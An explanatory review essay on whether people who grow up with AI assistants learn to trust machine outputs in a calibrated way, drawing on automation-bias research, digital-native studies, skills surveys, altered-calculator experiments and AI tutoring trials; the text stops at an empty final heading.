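# Does growing up with AI assistants produce better calibrated trust in machine outputs?

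## What calibrated trust means and what familiarity could change

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with a machine's reliability, so that a person accepts the machine's right outputs and rejects its wrong ones. Engineers and psychologists developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s while studying autopilots, process plants and other automation. It now matters for human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), in which a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. For example, a radiologist might review an AI system's reading of a brain scan. The review reduces harm only if the radiologist catches the wrong readings and lets the right ones stand, because approving everything would leave every error in place and overruling everything would lose whatever the system does better than the person.

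Many people expect those who have used AI assistants since childhood to have learned when to believe them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) call cadets at the US military academy at West Point "AI natives" and give their experience with AI, together with their military training, as a reason to think they are less prone to over-rely on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by twenty researchers, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to appoint people to it and train them. Oversight should get easier with each generation if familiarity is enough, but otherwise people who grew up with AI assistants will still need that training.

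### Trust, reliance and automation bias

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the machine's output. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on machines they distrust when they have no alternative.

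Trust is poorly calibrated when it is too high or too low for the machine, and Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system unattended for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Lee and See also want trust to have resolution and specificity. Trust has low resolution if it barely changes between an excellent system and a poor one. Specific trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. This matters a good deal with chatbots, since one assistant may be dependable on grammar and poor on case law.

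For single outputs, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments by Raees and Papangelis (2026), defines over-reliance as accepting an output that is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting one that is right. Some studies call under-reliance algorithm aversion. It can be as deadly as over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 the combat system of the warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but that the crew rejected the output and shot the aircraft down.

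Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own checking. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her work with Kathleen Mosier, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

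Skitka's main experiment produced both kinds of error. Eighty undergraduates flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. On average, those with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. The aid was right so often that its benefits outweighed the new errors, so a manager looking only at total performance might never notice them.

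### The acceptance gap

A useful measure of calibrated trust has to count right and wrong outputs separately. The acceptance gap is the share of right outputs a person accepts minus the share of wrong outputs they accept. It is 100 points for someone who accepts every right output and no wrong ones. It is zero for someone who accepts everything or nothing, and it averages zero for someone who decides by coin toss.

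Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and three people review them.

| Reviewer | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Acceptance gap | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 of 90 (94%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 14 points | 87 of 100 |
| B | 81 of 90 (90%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 70 points | 89 of 100 |
| C | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 points | 82 of 100 |

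Reviewer A lets eight errors through and reviewer B lets through two, but B also rejects nine right outputs where A rejects five, which takes some time. The difference barely shows in the number of correct decisions, because wrong outputs are rare. It wouldn't show at all in a questionnaire, because all three reviewers could truthfully answer that the system is right about nine times in ten and that they trust it a great deal. Reviewer C's level of trust exactly matches the system's average reliability, but C is no use as an overseer because C accepts nine outputs in every ten at random.

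Skitka's students show the same thing with real data. They put the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was in fact 94%, so on a survey they would have passed for people who trusted it too little. Their behaviour was another matter. They responded correctly to 94% of the events on which the aid was right and followed 65% of its wrong instructions, which works out at an acceptance gap of about 29 points. (Skitka's table of correlations has students who thought the aid erred more often making fewer errors themselves, although her text at one point states the reverse.)

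Other studies have found a similar mismatch. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it, and found it quite low on average. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) tested 17 military aviators on a simulator. Neither their general inclination to trust technology nor their stated trust in the specific automation predicted how much they used it, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest link. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students complained that AI systems invented facts and were weak at mathematics, but still relied on them heavily.

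Many behavioural studies fall short too. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that past research often measures the uptake of good advice and of bad advice separately. Other studies count how often people agree with an AI system or switch to its answer. Raees and Papangelis object that neither count records whether the answer was right.

Signal detection theory, the psychology of telling signals from noise, explains why both halves are necessary. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses it to separate an overseer's sensitivity (how well they detect errors) from their response bias (how readily they report an error on given evidence). A person who becomes more trusting of all outputs accepts more right ones and more wrong ones. Their response bias has changed, but their sensitivity may not have.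 Growing up with AI assistants might make people readier to accept whatever an assistant produces, or better at telling its good answers from its bad ones, and only the latter would improve their calibration.

People's trust in AI advice is only modestly calibrated to begin with. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on topics from skin cancer to faked videos. When a person's own judgment differed from the AI system's, the person adopted the system's advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong, a gap of 14 points.

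That figure leaves out cases where the person and machine agreed from the start. If agreement counts as acceptance, the same data give roughly 82% and 55%, a gap of about 27 points. Both figures are correct, but readers comparing gaps across studies need to know which method each study used. Raees and Papangelis also point out that a person may "accept" a right answer because they had already reached it alone, which is evidence of skill at the task but not much evidence of how well they judge the machine. Most of the experiments they reviewed therefore asked for an unaided answer first. Gaps based on few outputs are also imprecise, since with only ten wrong outputs, a single decision moves the gap by ten points.

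### What familiarity could change

Familiarity could improve calibration by giving people practice. In Lee and See's account, trust changes as a person sees what a machine does. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, treats calibrated trust as the best outcome of this process. Someone who has asked chatbots thousands of questions has had many chances to catch one inventing a source or getting a sum wrong. They may also be less in awe of chatbots than someone who first used one at fifty, and more willing to argue back.

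In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer, though the transcripts do not show whether the disputed answers were wrong. Being at ease with a machine also doesn't necessarily make people careless. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53% of its failures and low scorers detected 19%.

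However, users learn this from practice only if they discover the mistakes. A student who copies a wrong date into an essay and gets a good mark will, if anything, trust the assistant more. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people came to rely more on a helpful chatbot than on a misleading one only when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. More accurate systems could leave trust less well calibrated, since users would have fewer errors to learn from. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review of automation bias in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

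Habit is the second worry. Lee and See report a study in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted it and relied on it more than students did. They also report field research in factories that linked exposure to computer systems with greater trust and acceptance. Both findings concern the amount of trust, and neither shows that the experienced group was better at spotting failures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites research that a little familiarity with a technology can breed overconfidence in it, and that drivers whose first automated system is a capable one carry their trust over to others that may be less capable. The paper also quotes a 2016 email from Tesla's then president, who was almost certainly well informed about the company's Autopilot. After testing it, he admitted that he had grown so comfortable that he drove past his exits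 while busy with emails and calls.

Overseers also need the skills to recognise an error. Adults who learned to calculate or write before AI assistants existed may let those skills decay, while children who have always had an assistant may never acquire them. Someone who cannot follow a proof will not spot a faulty one, however much experience they have with chatbots. Berger and colleagues point to studies in which people who relied on satellite navigation learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately. In their own data, how well people did a task alone strongly predicted how well they did it with AI advice. But they found no systematic difference in how strong and weak performers used the advice, so the strong performers may have done better mainly because they started with better answers.

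Much of the disagreement comes from the word "familiarity", which can refer to a person's age, their years of use, their knowledge of how AI systems work and fail (AI literacy), or their skill in the task they are checking. People often have one of these without the others. A 20-year-old student may have used chatbots daily for four years without knowing why they invent references, while a 60-year-old radiologist who first tried one last month can see at once that it has misread a scan. The argument that practice improves calibration concerns years of use, and it is strong when errors come to light quickly. When they don't, the argument is weak, and the person checking must rely on AI literacy and skill in the task, which somebody usually has to teach.

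### Age, cohort and date of study

A difference between young and old people would not settle the question either. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak et al., 2017) compared the trust of young adults, military personnel and older adults. Suppose that in a similar comparison, 20-year-olds accepted fewer wrong outputs than 70-year-olds. Their age might explain it, through quicker perception or better memory, in which case the advantage would fade as they grew older. Or it might be a cohort effect, caused by when they were born and what they grew up with, which they would keep for life. Only a cohort effect would support the belief that growing up with AI assistants improves calibration, and researchers would still have to show that the assistants caused it rather than some other feature of those years.

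The date of the study also matters, because people who took part in 2016 and in 2026 faced different machines and had read different news about them. Age, cohort and date are linked, since year of birth plus age gives the date. A survey in a single year mixes age with cohort. Following one group as it grows older mixes age with date. Testing 20-year-olds now and other 20-year-olds in ten years holds age fixed but mixes cohort with date.

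Nobody raised with chatbots from early childhood is an adult yet. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A child who was three then is now seven and will turn 18 in 2037, while a person who is 20 today was already 16. All the evidence on how people raised with chatbots will behave as adults is therefore indirect. It concerns other machines, children, young adults who first used chatbots in their teens, and professionals with varying experience of automation. It also includes the record of an earlier generation, the "digital natives" whom the writer Marc Prensky in 2001 supposed to be fluent in digital technology because they had grown up with it.

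An ideal study would compare adults of the same age and education, some of whom had used AI assistants since early childhood and some of whom had started in their teens or later. Participants would first do a task unaided, then judge the same outputs from the same system, including some plausible but wrong ones. The researchers would record years of use, test AI literacy, and measure each person's acceptance gap both with and without feedback afterwards on whether an output was right. They would also train half of each group to check outputs. To separate the effect of birth cohort from that of the test date, they would repeat the study years later with people born later, using an archived copy of the same system. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up with or without chatbots, and families that choose early use are likely to differ from others in income and schooling too.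 The comparison would therefore have to rely on chance differences, such as neighbouring school districts that adopted assistants in different years.

If early users accepted both right and wrong outputs more often than late starters, by the same amount, childhood use would have made them more trusting but no better calibrated. Better calibration would mean a wider gap between how often they accepted right outputs and how often they accepted wrong ones. If early users had a wider gap but it disappeared once researchers compared people of equal unaided skill, it would be due to whatever had taught them the task. If the wider gap remained, it would support the expectation that growing up with AI assistants improves calibration. Whether familiarity could replace training would depend on how well untrained early users did compared with late starters who had learned to check outputs.

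## The digital native claim and what skills tests found

Researchers have had 25 years to test the idea that people born in the 1980s and 1990s are "digital natives". Most of their evidence concerns computers and websites rather than AI assistants, but some of it covers the ability to tell reliable information from unreliable, which human oversight depends on.

### What Prensky claimed

In *Digital Natives, Digital Immigrants*, Prensky (2001) argued that American students had changed so radically that schools no longer suited them. He said they had spent their whole lives among computers, video games and mobile phones, and so "think and process information fundamentally differently" from earlier generations. He called them natives because they had spoken the language of computers from childhood. Everyone older was a digital immigrant, who might learn the language but would keep an accent,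 such as printing out emails or phoning to ask whether one had arrived. He argued that teachers, who were mostly immigrants, would have to teach faster, less step by step and with much more use of computer games.

His first evidence was an estimate that the average graduate had spent more than 10,000 hours on video games and fewer than 5,000 reading. For the games figure, he took a survey average of 1.5 hours a day, raised it to 1.8 on the assumption that play had since increased, and multiplied by 15 years. For the reading figure, he used one man's online list of the 1,300 or so books he had read by the end of college. He described these numbers as order-of-magnitude approximations, which is fair, but they measure only exposure.

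He drew on neuroscience and social psychology to argue that this exposure could produce a different kind of mind. Rats in stimulating cages develop thicker sensory areas in the brain, musicians have a larger cerebellum than other people, and people from different cultures reason differently. Such changes take many hours of focused attention, which he argued video games demand. But he acknowledged that nobody had yet looked at digital natives' brains to see whether they differed.

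Prensky also cited educational games that had worked. For instance, diabetic children who played a game about managing their condition later made 77% fewer urgent visits to the doctor. Such results show that children can learn from educational games, but none of these studies compared one generation with another. Prensky ran a company that made training games, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

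Very few of the skills he credited to digital natives concerned judgment. Most were visual and spatial, such as picturing objects in three dimensions, watching several places on a screen at once and reacting quickly. The skill most relevant to calibrated trust was what he called inductive discovery, in which a player observes how something on the screen behaves, forms hypotheses and works out its rules. Someone good at this might well learn when an AI assistant tends to fail. But he also thought digital natives might have lost some of their capacity for reflection, which he described as the process of learning from experience, because fast media left so little time for it. If he was right, users could spend thousands of hours with a machine and learn less about it than one would expect.

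### What the reviewers found

Bennett, Maton and Kervin (2008), in *The 'digital natives' debate*, reviewed the existing surveys. In one, of 4,374 students at 13 American institutions, almost everyone used email and a word processor, but only about 21% made their own content for the web, and many had weaker skills than the label implied. Two Australian surveys found that only about a fifth of university students kept a blog or downloaded podcasts. Among schoolchildren, internet use varied with age, family income and home background. Bennett and her co-authors likened the debate to a moral panic, the sociologists' term for public alarm out of proportion to the evidence. They suggested that there may be as much variation within the generation as between generations, but the surveys they discussed didn't measure this, since they were mostly of young people and had no older group for comparison.

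They also doubted that everyday skills carry over to harder tasks. A child who can find cheats for a computer game online can't necessarily tell whether a website is useful for a school project. In one classroom study they cite, researchers watched middle-school pupils make "hasty, random choices with little thought and evaluation".

*Digital natives* (Helsper and Eynon, 2009) includes the missing older group. Helsper and Eynon analysed a 2007 survey of 2,350 people in Britain aged 14 and over, of whom 1,578 used the internet. They separated three things that the word "native" combines: age, years online, and how many of twelve kinds of online activity a person did. Among internet users, age and years online had practically no correlation (0.02), so younger users had not, on the whole, been online any longer than older ones. The researchers could therefore compare people of different ages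 who had been online for the same number of years.

Younger users were more likely to turn to the internet first for information, to multitask and to feel confident, even after Helsper and Eynon controlled for the other factors. But the range of things people did online usually predicted these habits better than age did, and the sharpest drop in internet use came only after 55. Range may have been the better predictor partly because the twelve activities used to measure it included fact-checking and other kinds of learning, which were also among the outcomes it was used to predict. A bigger limitation is that the survey relied on people's own accounts of what they did and how skilled they were, and did not test any skills. Helsper and Eynon warned that someone who goes to the internet first may still be poor at assessing what they find.

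Helsper and Eynon's figures on confidence show why self-ratings are a weak substitute for a test. Of people who had been online for less than six months, 51% called their own skills good or excellent, compared with 28% of those online for six months to a year. A few more months of practice probably didn't make people worse. Helsper and Eynon suggest a honeymoon period, after which new users realise how much they can't do.

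Kirschner and De Bruyckere (2017) concluded in *The myths of the digital native and the multitasker* that growing up in a digital world does not by itself make anyone skilled with information, and that this generation's supposed ability to multitask does not exist. According to Big Think's summary, they drew on international studies in which students born after 1984 mostly had basic skills, such as using office software, sending messages and browsing the web. Discover's *There are no digital natives* adds that nearly twice as many of these young people call themselves digitally proficient as actually are.

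These reviews had less influence than one might expect. In *The rise and fall (?) of the digital natives*, Judd used internet searches and journal articles published up to 2017 to show that interest in the idea remained strong. In a 2020 chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Eynon argued that the idea does harm because adults who assume children already have the skills give them less help.

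### Three rounds of testing 14-year-olds

The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) tests skills directly. Pupils in their eighth year of school, most of them about 14, work through tasks on a computer, such as finding, judging and presenting information. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) ran the study in 2013, 2018 and 2023. The latest round covered 35 education systems and more than 130,000 pupils, according to the IEA (2024).

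The study sorts pupils into levels, and Level 2 is the usual benchmark. Pupils who reach it can gather and manage information in basic, clearly specified tasks and create simple documents with a conventional layout. Those below it can carry out basic operations and follow explicit instructions, but show no independent judgment of what they read. The European Union wants fewer than 15% of pupils to be below Level 2 by 2030. In 2023, slightly more than half of pupils were below it on average across all the education systems tested, including those outside the EU.

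Fraillon's *Digital Natives*, a 2026 brief for the IEA, compared the three rounds. In the seven countries with comparable results for 2013 and 2023, including Germany and South Korea, the share of pupils at Level 2 or above fell by an average of 11 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in six. Over the same decade, the share who said they used computers at school every day rose by an average of 39 points. In a partly different group of countries with comparable results for 2018 and 2023, the share at Level 2 or above fell by 5 points while daily use rose by 19. NCES's *U.S. Eighth-Graders' Scores Decline on International Assessment* (2024) reports that the average US score fell from 519 in 2018, when the country first took part, to 482 in 2023, when a quarter of pupils were below even Level 1.

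The pupils were about 14 each time, so this comparison holds age fixed. The later group had far more contact with computers at school and scored lower, so more exposure was not enough by itself to raise scores. But other factors may explain the decline. The pandemic closed schools between the second and third rounds, and teenagers who do most things on a phone may have less practice at the kind of work in the test. Exposure might even have helped a little while something else lowered scores by more. National averages also cannot show whether the pupils who used computers most were the ones who did badly.

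The figure for use may overstate the increase, because the question was about computers in 2013 and about information and communications technology, a broader category, in later rounds. The figure also leaves out use at home, where digital natives supposedly do most of their learning.

The individual tasks from 2023 are more informative than the trend, because they separate operating a computer from judging what is on it. These are Fraillon's averages across countries:

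| Task | Pupils who succeeded |
|---|---|
| Open at least one of two links in a document | 94% |
| Download a file from a chat message | 87% |
| Open both links | 73% |
| Give one sign that a crowd-sourced website is, or is not, credible | 32% |
| Describe at least one way to check that a website is reliable | 24% |
| Give one piece of evidence that two articles differ in bias | 19% |
| Give one sign that a website advertising a product may not be credible | 16% |
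| Describe two ways to check that a website is reliable | 4% |

Some of the difference comes from the form of the questions. Pupils can open a link with a click, but they have to describe a check in words, and some may sense that a website is dubious without being able to explain why. Still, 24% is very low for a question where any sensible method counts, such as looking up who runs the site.

The share of pupils who could describe one check also varied by country, from 7% in the lowest-scoring country to 52% in the highest. Access to computers varies too, but being born in 2009 does not guarantee the skill.

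Fraillon argues that exposure is not enough, so schools must teach these skills explicitly. His data support the first claim better than the second. Of 34 countries, 30 already named the evaluation of online sources explicitly in their curriculum, and the other four implied it. Either many schools do not teach what the curriculum prescribes or the teaching does not work very well. Experiments with lessons in checking websites are better evidence of what instruction can do.

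On average, 84% of pupils said they could judge at least moderately well whether to trust information on the internet. That figure isn't directly comparable with the test results, because "moderately well" is vague and a pupil might reasonably claim it without knowing two separate ways to check a website. Even so, the gap between 84% and 24% is hard to explain by wording alone.

The pupils' confidence also had some basis. When Fraillon divided 30 countries into three groups by how confident their pupils were, the more confident groups did slightly better on the evaluation tasks, with one exception that was not statistically significant. This comparison between countries doesn't show whether the confident pupils within each country were the able ones. American adults seem to judge their own ability better. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* found that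 people in all demographic groups had a good sense of how well they could tell true news from false.

ICILS provides limited evidence about calibration in the full sense, because several of its tasks require pupils to give reasons to doubt a source and none records how often they accept good sources and reject bad ones. A pupil who distrusted every website on principle could do quite well on the advertising task. The study also didn't test adults. If only a quarter of 50-year-olds could describe a way to check a website, the pupils' poor results would be no worse than their parents'.

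### How younger and older adults compare

The best evidence for the digital native idea comes from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65. Its first cycle, in the 2010s, included a test of solving problems with digital tools, such as finding and evaluating information on a computer. More than 40% of people aged 25 to 34 reached the higher levels, compared with about 10% of those aged 55 to 65, according to the OECD's *Adult problem solving skills*. Overall, 26% of adults did not take the test because they were unable or unwilling to use a computer, and older people were much more likely to lack the basic skills it required.

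That large difference is evidence that digital skill varies with age. But most of the 25- to 34-year-olds had grown up before smartphones, so their advantage did not depend on having had one since childhood. Many young adults also scored poorly. In American results reported by NCEE, an education research organisation, 60% of the youngest group scored below Level 2 in digital problem solving, compared with 83% of people aged 66 to 74.

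The latest round, in 2023, cannot show whether the gap in digital skill has closed, because the OECD replaced the digital test with one of "adaptive problem solving", which covers physical and social resources as well as digital ones. According to a newer edition of *Adult problem solving skills*, it did so partly to avoid confusing skill at solving problems with skill at using computers. People aged 25 to 34 did best on average, followed by those aged 16 to 24, and people aged 55 to 65 did worst. The order was the same in literacy and numeracy, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

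Younger adults' advantage extends to reading and arithmetic, so it probably has causes other than computers. One may be education. The share of 25- to 34-year-olds with a degree or other tertiary qualification rose from 27% in 2000 to 48% in 2021, and adults with such a qualification scored 33 points higher in literacy, on a 500-point scale, than those who had only finished secondary school. Another possible cause is ageing, though the OECD cautions that a single round of testing cannot separate its effects from differences between generations. The pattern also has exceptions, such as New Zealand, where the youngest adults had the lowest average scores in both literacy and numeracy.

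Older adults were better than younger adults at telling true headlines from false ones in *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 31 American experiments with 11,561 adults. They were also more inclined to call any headline false. The analysis used signal detection theory to measure this bias separately from the ability to tell true from false. Across all ages, participants judged 69% of true headlines and 33% of false ones to be true.

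"Older" here means roughly 48 to 88, according to heise online's *Meta-analysis*, so many of these people first used the internet as adults. Sultan suggested to the Association for Psychological Science that they may have judged better because they knew more about politics and had more experience generally. That would be an effect of age, and digital natives might catch up as they get older. It could equally be a cohort effect, if people who learned to read the news before the internet learned to read it more critically. The experiments can't distinguish an age effect from a cohort effect. Many of them also recruited people online, and older people who sign up that way may be unusually comfortable with computers, although comparisons with offline studies suggest that this makes little difference.

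Older people do not always act on their better judgment. *One Dose Is Not Enough* cites research in which Americans over 65 were seven times more likely than those aged 18 to 29 to share political fake news. Sultan suggests that people may know a story is false and share it for other reasons. Weaker digital skills and poorer memory could also explain the difference.

The ability to tell real news from fake is still developing in early adolescence. In *The development of media truth discernment and fake news detection*, Lemaire, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked 432 French pupils aged 11 to 14 and 132 young adults to rate the accuracy of real and fake headlines. The 11-year-olds did not rate real headlines significantly higher than fake ones. Older pupils did better, and the young adults did better than the 14-year-olds. ICILS tests pupils before this ability has finished developing, so some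 of those who failed its hardest tasks will probably improve without special teaching. However, everyone saw the same headlines, so some of the improvement may reflect what adults know about the world.

### Which skills come with exposure

Children learn to operate digital devices largely by using them. They learn to open links, download files, find their way around new software and try things without reading the manual. This is probably because they can see their mistakes at once. A child who presses the wrong button sees that nothing happened and presses another. Some older adults never had that practice, which would explain why so many could not begin the OECD's digital test.

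People get no such signal when they misjudge information. A pupil who believes a false claim on a well-designed website usually sees nothing to show that it is false, and may never find out. More hours online then mean more claims believed or doubted without correction. They can also make pupils' judgment worse, because people find a claim more plausible when they have seen it before. Lemaire and colleagues found that this repetition effect was as strong in adults as in 11-year-olds, and slightly stronger for fake headlines than for real ones.

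Judging information well seems to draw on abilities that have little to do with computers. In the American experiments, analytical thinking mattered more than age. The researchers measured it with puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer, so a high score indicates a habit of stopping to check. In the French study, performance on similar puzzles statistically accounted for about 29% of the improvement with age. In the American experiments, formal education made no clear difference to how well people told true headlines from false, although more educated people were slightly more likely to call headlines true.

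The skills of using AI assistants probably divide in the same way. Children will learn through use how to phrase a request, ask for a shorter answer or start again when the reply is useless, because they can see the result. Judging whether a fluent answer is true is much more like judging whether a website is reliable, except that a chatbot's answer may arrive without an author or publisher to look up. A person who has used an assistant every day from the age of six could be highly skilled at getting answers but no better than anyone else at knowing which to reject.

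## Calculators that give wrong answers

Most of today's students have always had a calculator available. Calculators are almost never wrong, so these students have had little practice at rejecting their answers. Psychologists have secretly altered calculators to give wrong answers to find out how students respond.

### The altered calculator

*When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) reports three experiments with 482 undergraduates at two American universities. The students thought they were trying out a tutoring program. They answered maths questions with an on-screen calculator that worked properly on most of the problems.

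In the first experiment, half of the 240 students had a calculator that added 15% to the answers to two of six problems. In the second and third, with 120 and 122 students, the calculator added 120% to the same two answers and also gave impossible answers to two new problems. The third experiment offered high scorers a chance of a $5 gift card. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they keyed in the problem again or overrode the calculator with the correct answer.

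| Problem | Correct answer | Answer shown | Suspicious, no prize | Suspicious, prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 21% | – |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 7% | – |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 61% | 55% |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 15% | 30% |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 58% | 39% |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26% | 38% |

These percentages cover only the students who used the calculator on the problem in question. They are calculated from the paper's counts because two of its printed percentages do not match those counts.

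Students whose calculator worked normally almost never re-checked it. If they accepted nearly every right answer, the acceptance gap in the first experiment was at most about 20 percentage points on the subtraction and 7 on the division. At the end of that experiment, only four of the 120 students with the altered calculator reported being suspicious of it. With the larger errors, 39% reported suspicion in the second experiment and 44% in the third.

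More numerate students were more likely to notice errors in all three experiments, but they were no less likely to use the calculator. Some students saw a bare subtraction, while others had to work out the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. In the second and third experiments, students were more likely to be suspicious when the problems had real-life wording. Making the errors larger had a clear effect only with this wording. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* reported that 47% of students showed no suspicion when told that a woman was 114, but that figure includes students who saw only the numbers.

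Delaying the answer by four seconds, which might have given students time to make their own estimate, had no detectable effect. A small chance of winning $5 didn't make them more suspicious either. LaCour and his co-authors take this as evidence that the students weren't simply unmotivated, but the prize was a weak incentive. The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you?* objects that people might check more carefully on a tax form or a loan application, and that nobody has time to question every tool they use. This is a fair defence of the students, since accepting whatever a calculator displays is sensible when it is right practically every time. But the habit leaves people badly prepared for a machine that is wrong more often.

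### Why checking takes skill

A student who divides 6,766 by 12 on a calculator and sees 648 can spot the error without doing the division by hand. Twelve times 600 is 7,200, which is more than 6,766, so the answer must be below 600. But the student has to know how to make that estimate, think of making it, and believe it over the calculator.

Many students struggle with the estimate itself. In *Computational Estimation Skill of College Students*, Hanson and Hogan (2000) tested 77 students and found them better at computing answers than at estimating them. They were particularly poor at multiplying and dividing decimals, which may be why so few of LaCour's students objected to 3.45 as the product of two numbers below one. LaCour and his co-authors cite research showing that students almost never estimate before calculating and tend not to evaluate the answer afterwards, so they notice an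 error only if it happens to catch their attention.

Even people who estimate well may not trust their own estimates. In a 1980 study, Reys, Bestgen and colleagues asked good estimators, both students and adults, to check their estimates on a calculator altered to give wrong answers. The estimators usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed their own was wrong. In *The authority of the calculator in the minds of college students* (1998), Glasgow and Reys again used an altered calculator to see how far highly numerate people defer to one.

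The adults in the 1980 study had learned arithmetic before pocket calculators were common, so people can defer to a machine they did not grow up with. This makes it harder to attribute the 2019 results to growing up with calculators. LaCour's experiments had no older group for comparison, and the researchers suggest repeating them with adults of different ages.

Teachers worried early on that calculators would make the skill needed to check their answers seem unnecessary. *Using research in teaching*, an article from the early years of the pocket calculator, warned that relying on one assumes the user can judge whether an answer is reasonable. The evidence that calculators weakened this skill is mixed. LaCour and his co-authors cite a review, mostly of studies from the 1980s and 1990s, that found no harm from using calculators in class, and more recent research that links heavier use to weaker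 mathematics. Weaker mathematics could be the cause of the heavier use, since people who are bad at arithmetic have more reason to use a calculator. Calculators are now too widespread for anyone to run a controlled experiment that would settle the question.

### Learning with an AI assistant

Researchers can still run such experiments with AI assistants. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints without giving away the answer.

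KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than those with only books, but scored 17% worse on a later test without AI. Those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the pupils with books. Bastani and her co-authors conclude that pupils used GPT Base, the ordinary chatbot, as a "crutch". These pupils would not have been able to see the problem from their practice scores. Someone who grew up working this way could have years of good homework marks and still be unable to tell whether a solution was right.

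*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) comes closer to measuring the skill an overseer needs. Its 52 participants were programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could produce the full correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on understanding the library's concepts, reading code that used it and finding errors in that code.

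The programmers with the assistant did worse on the quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with the assistant and 67% without, a gap of 17 percentage points, but the difference given in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the group without AI running into more errors during the tasks and having to fix them unaided.

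How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Started with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
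| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may have been better or keener learners to begin with. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people would remember, or catch up on, after months of work with the library. Still, because programmers were randomly assigned, having the assistant likely lowered the average score. Programmers without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience, so experience did not obviously prevent this. It was also hard to keep people from using AI. In one pilot study, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in the next about 25% did so despite an explicit warning.

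### When AI tutors helped

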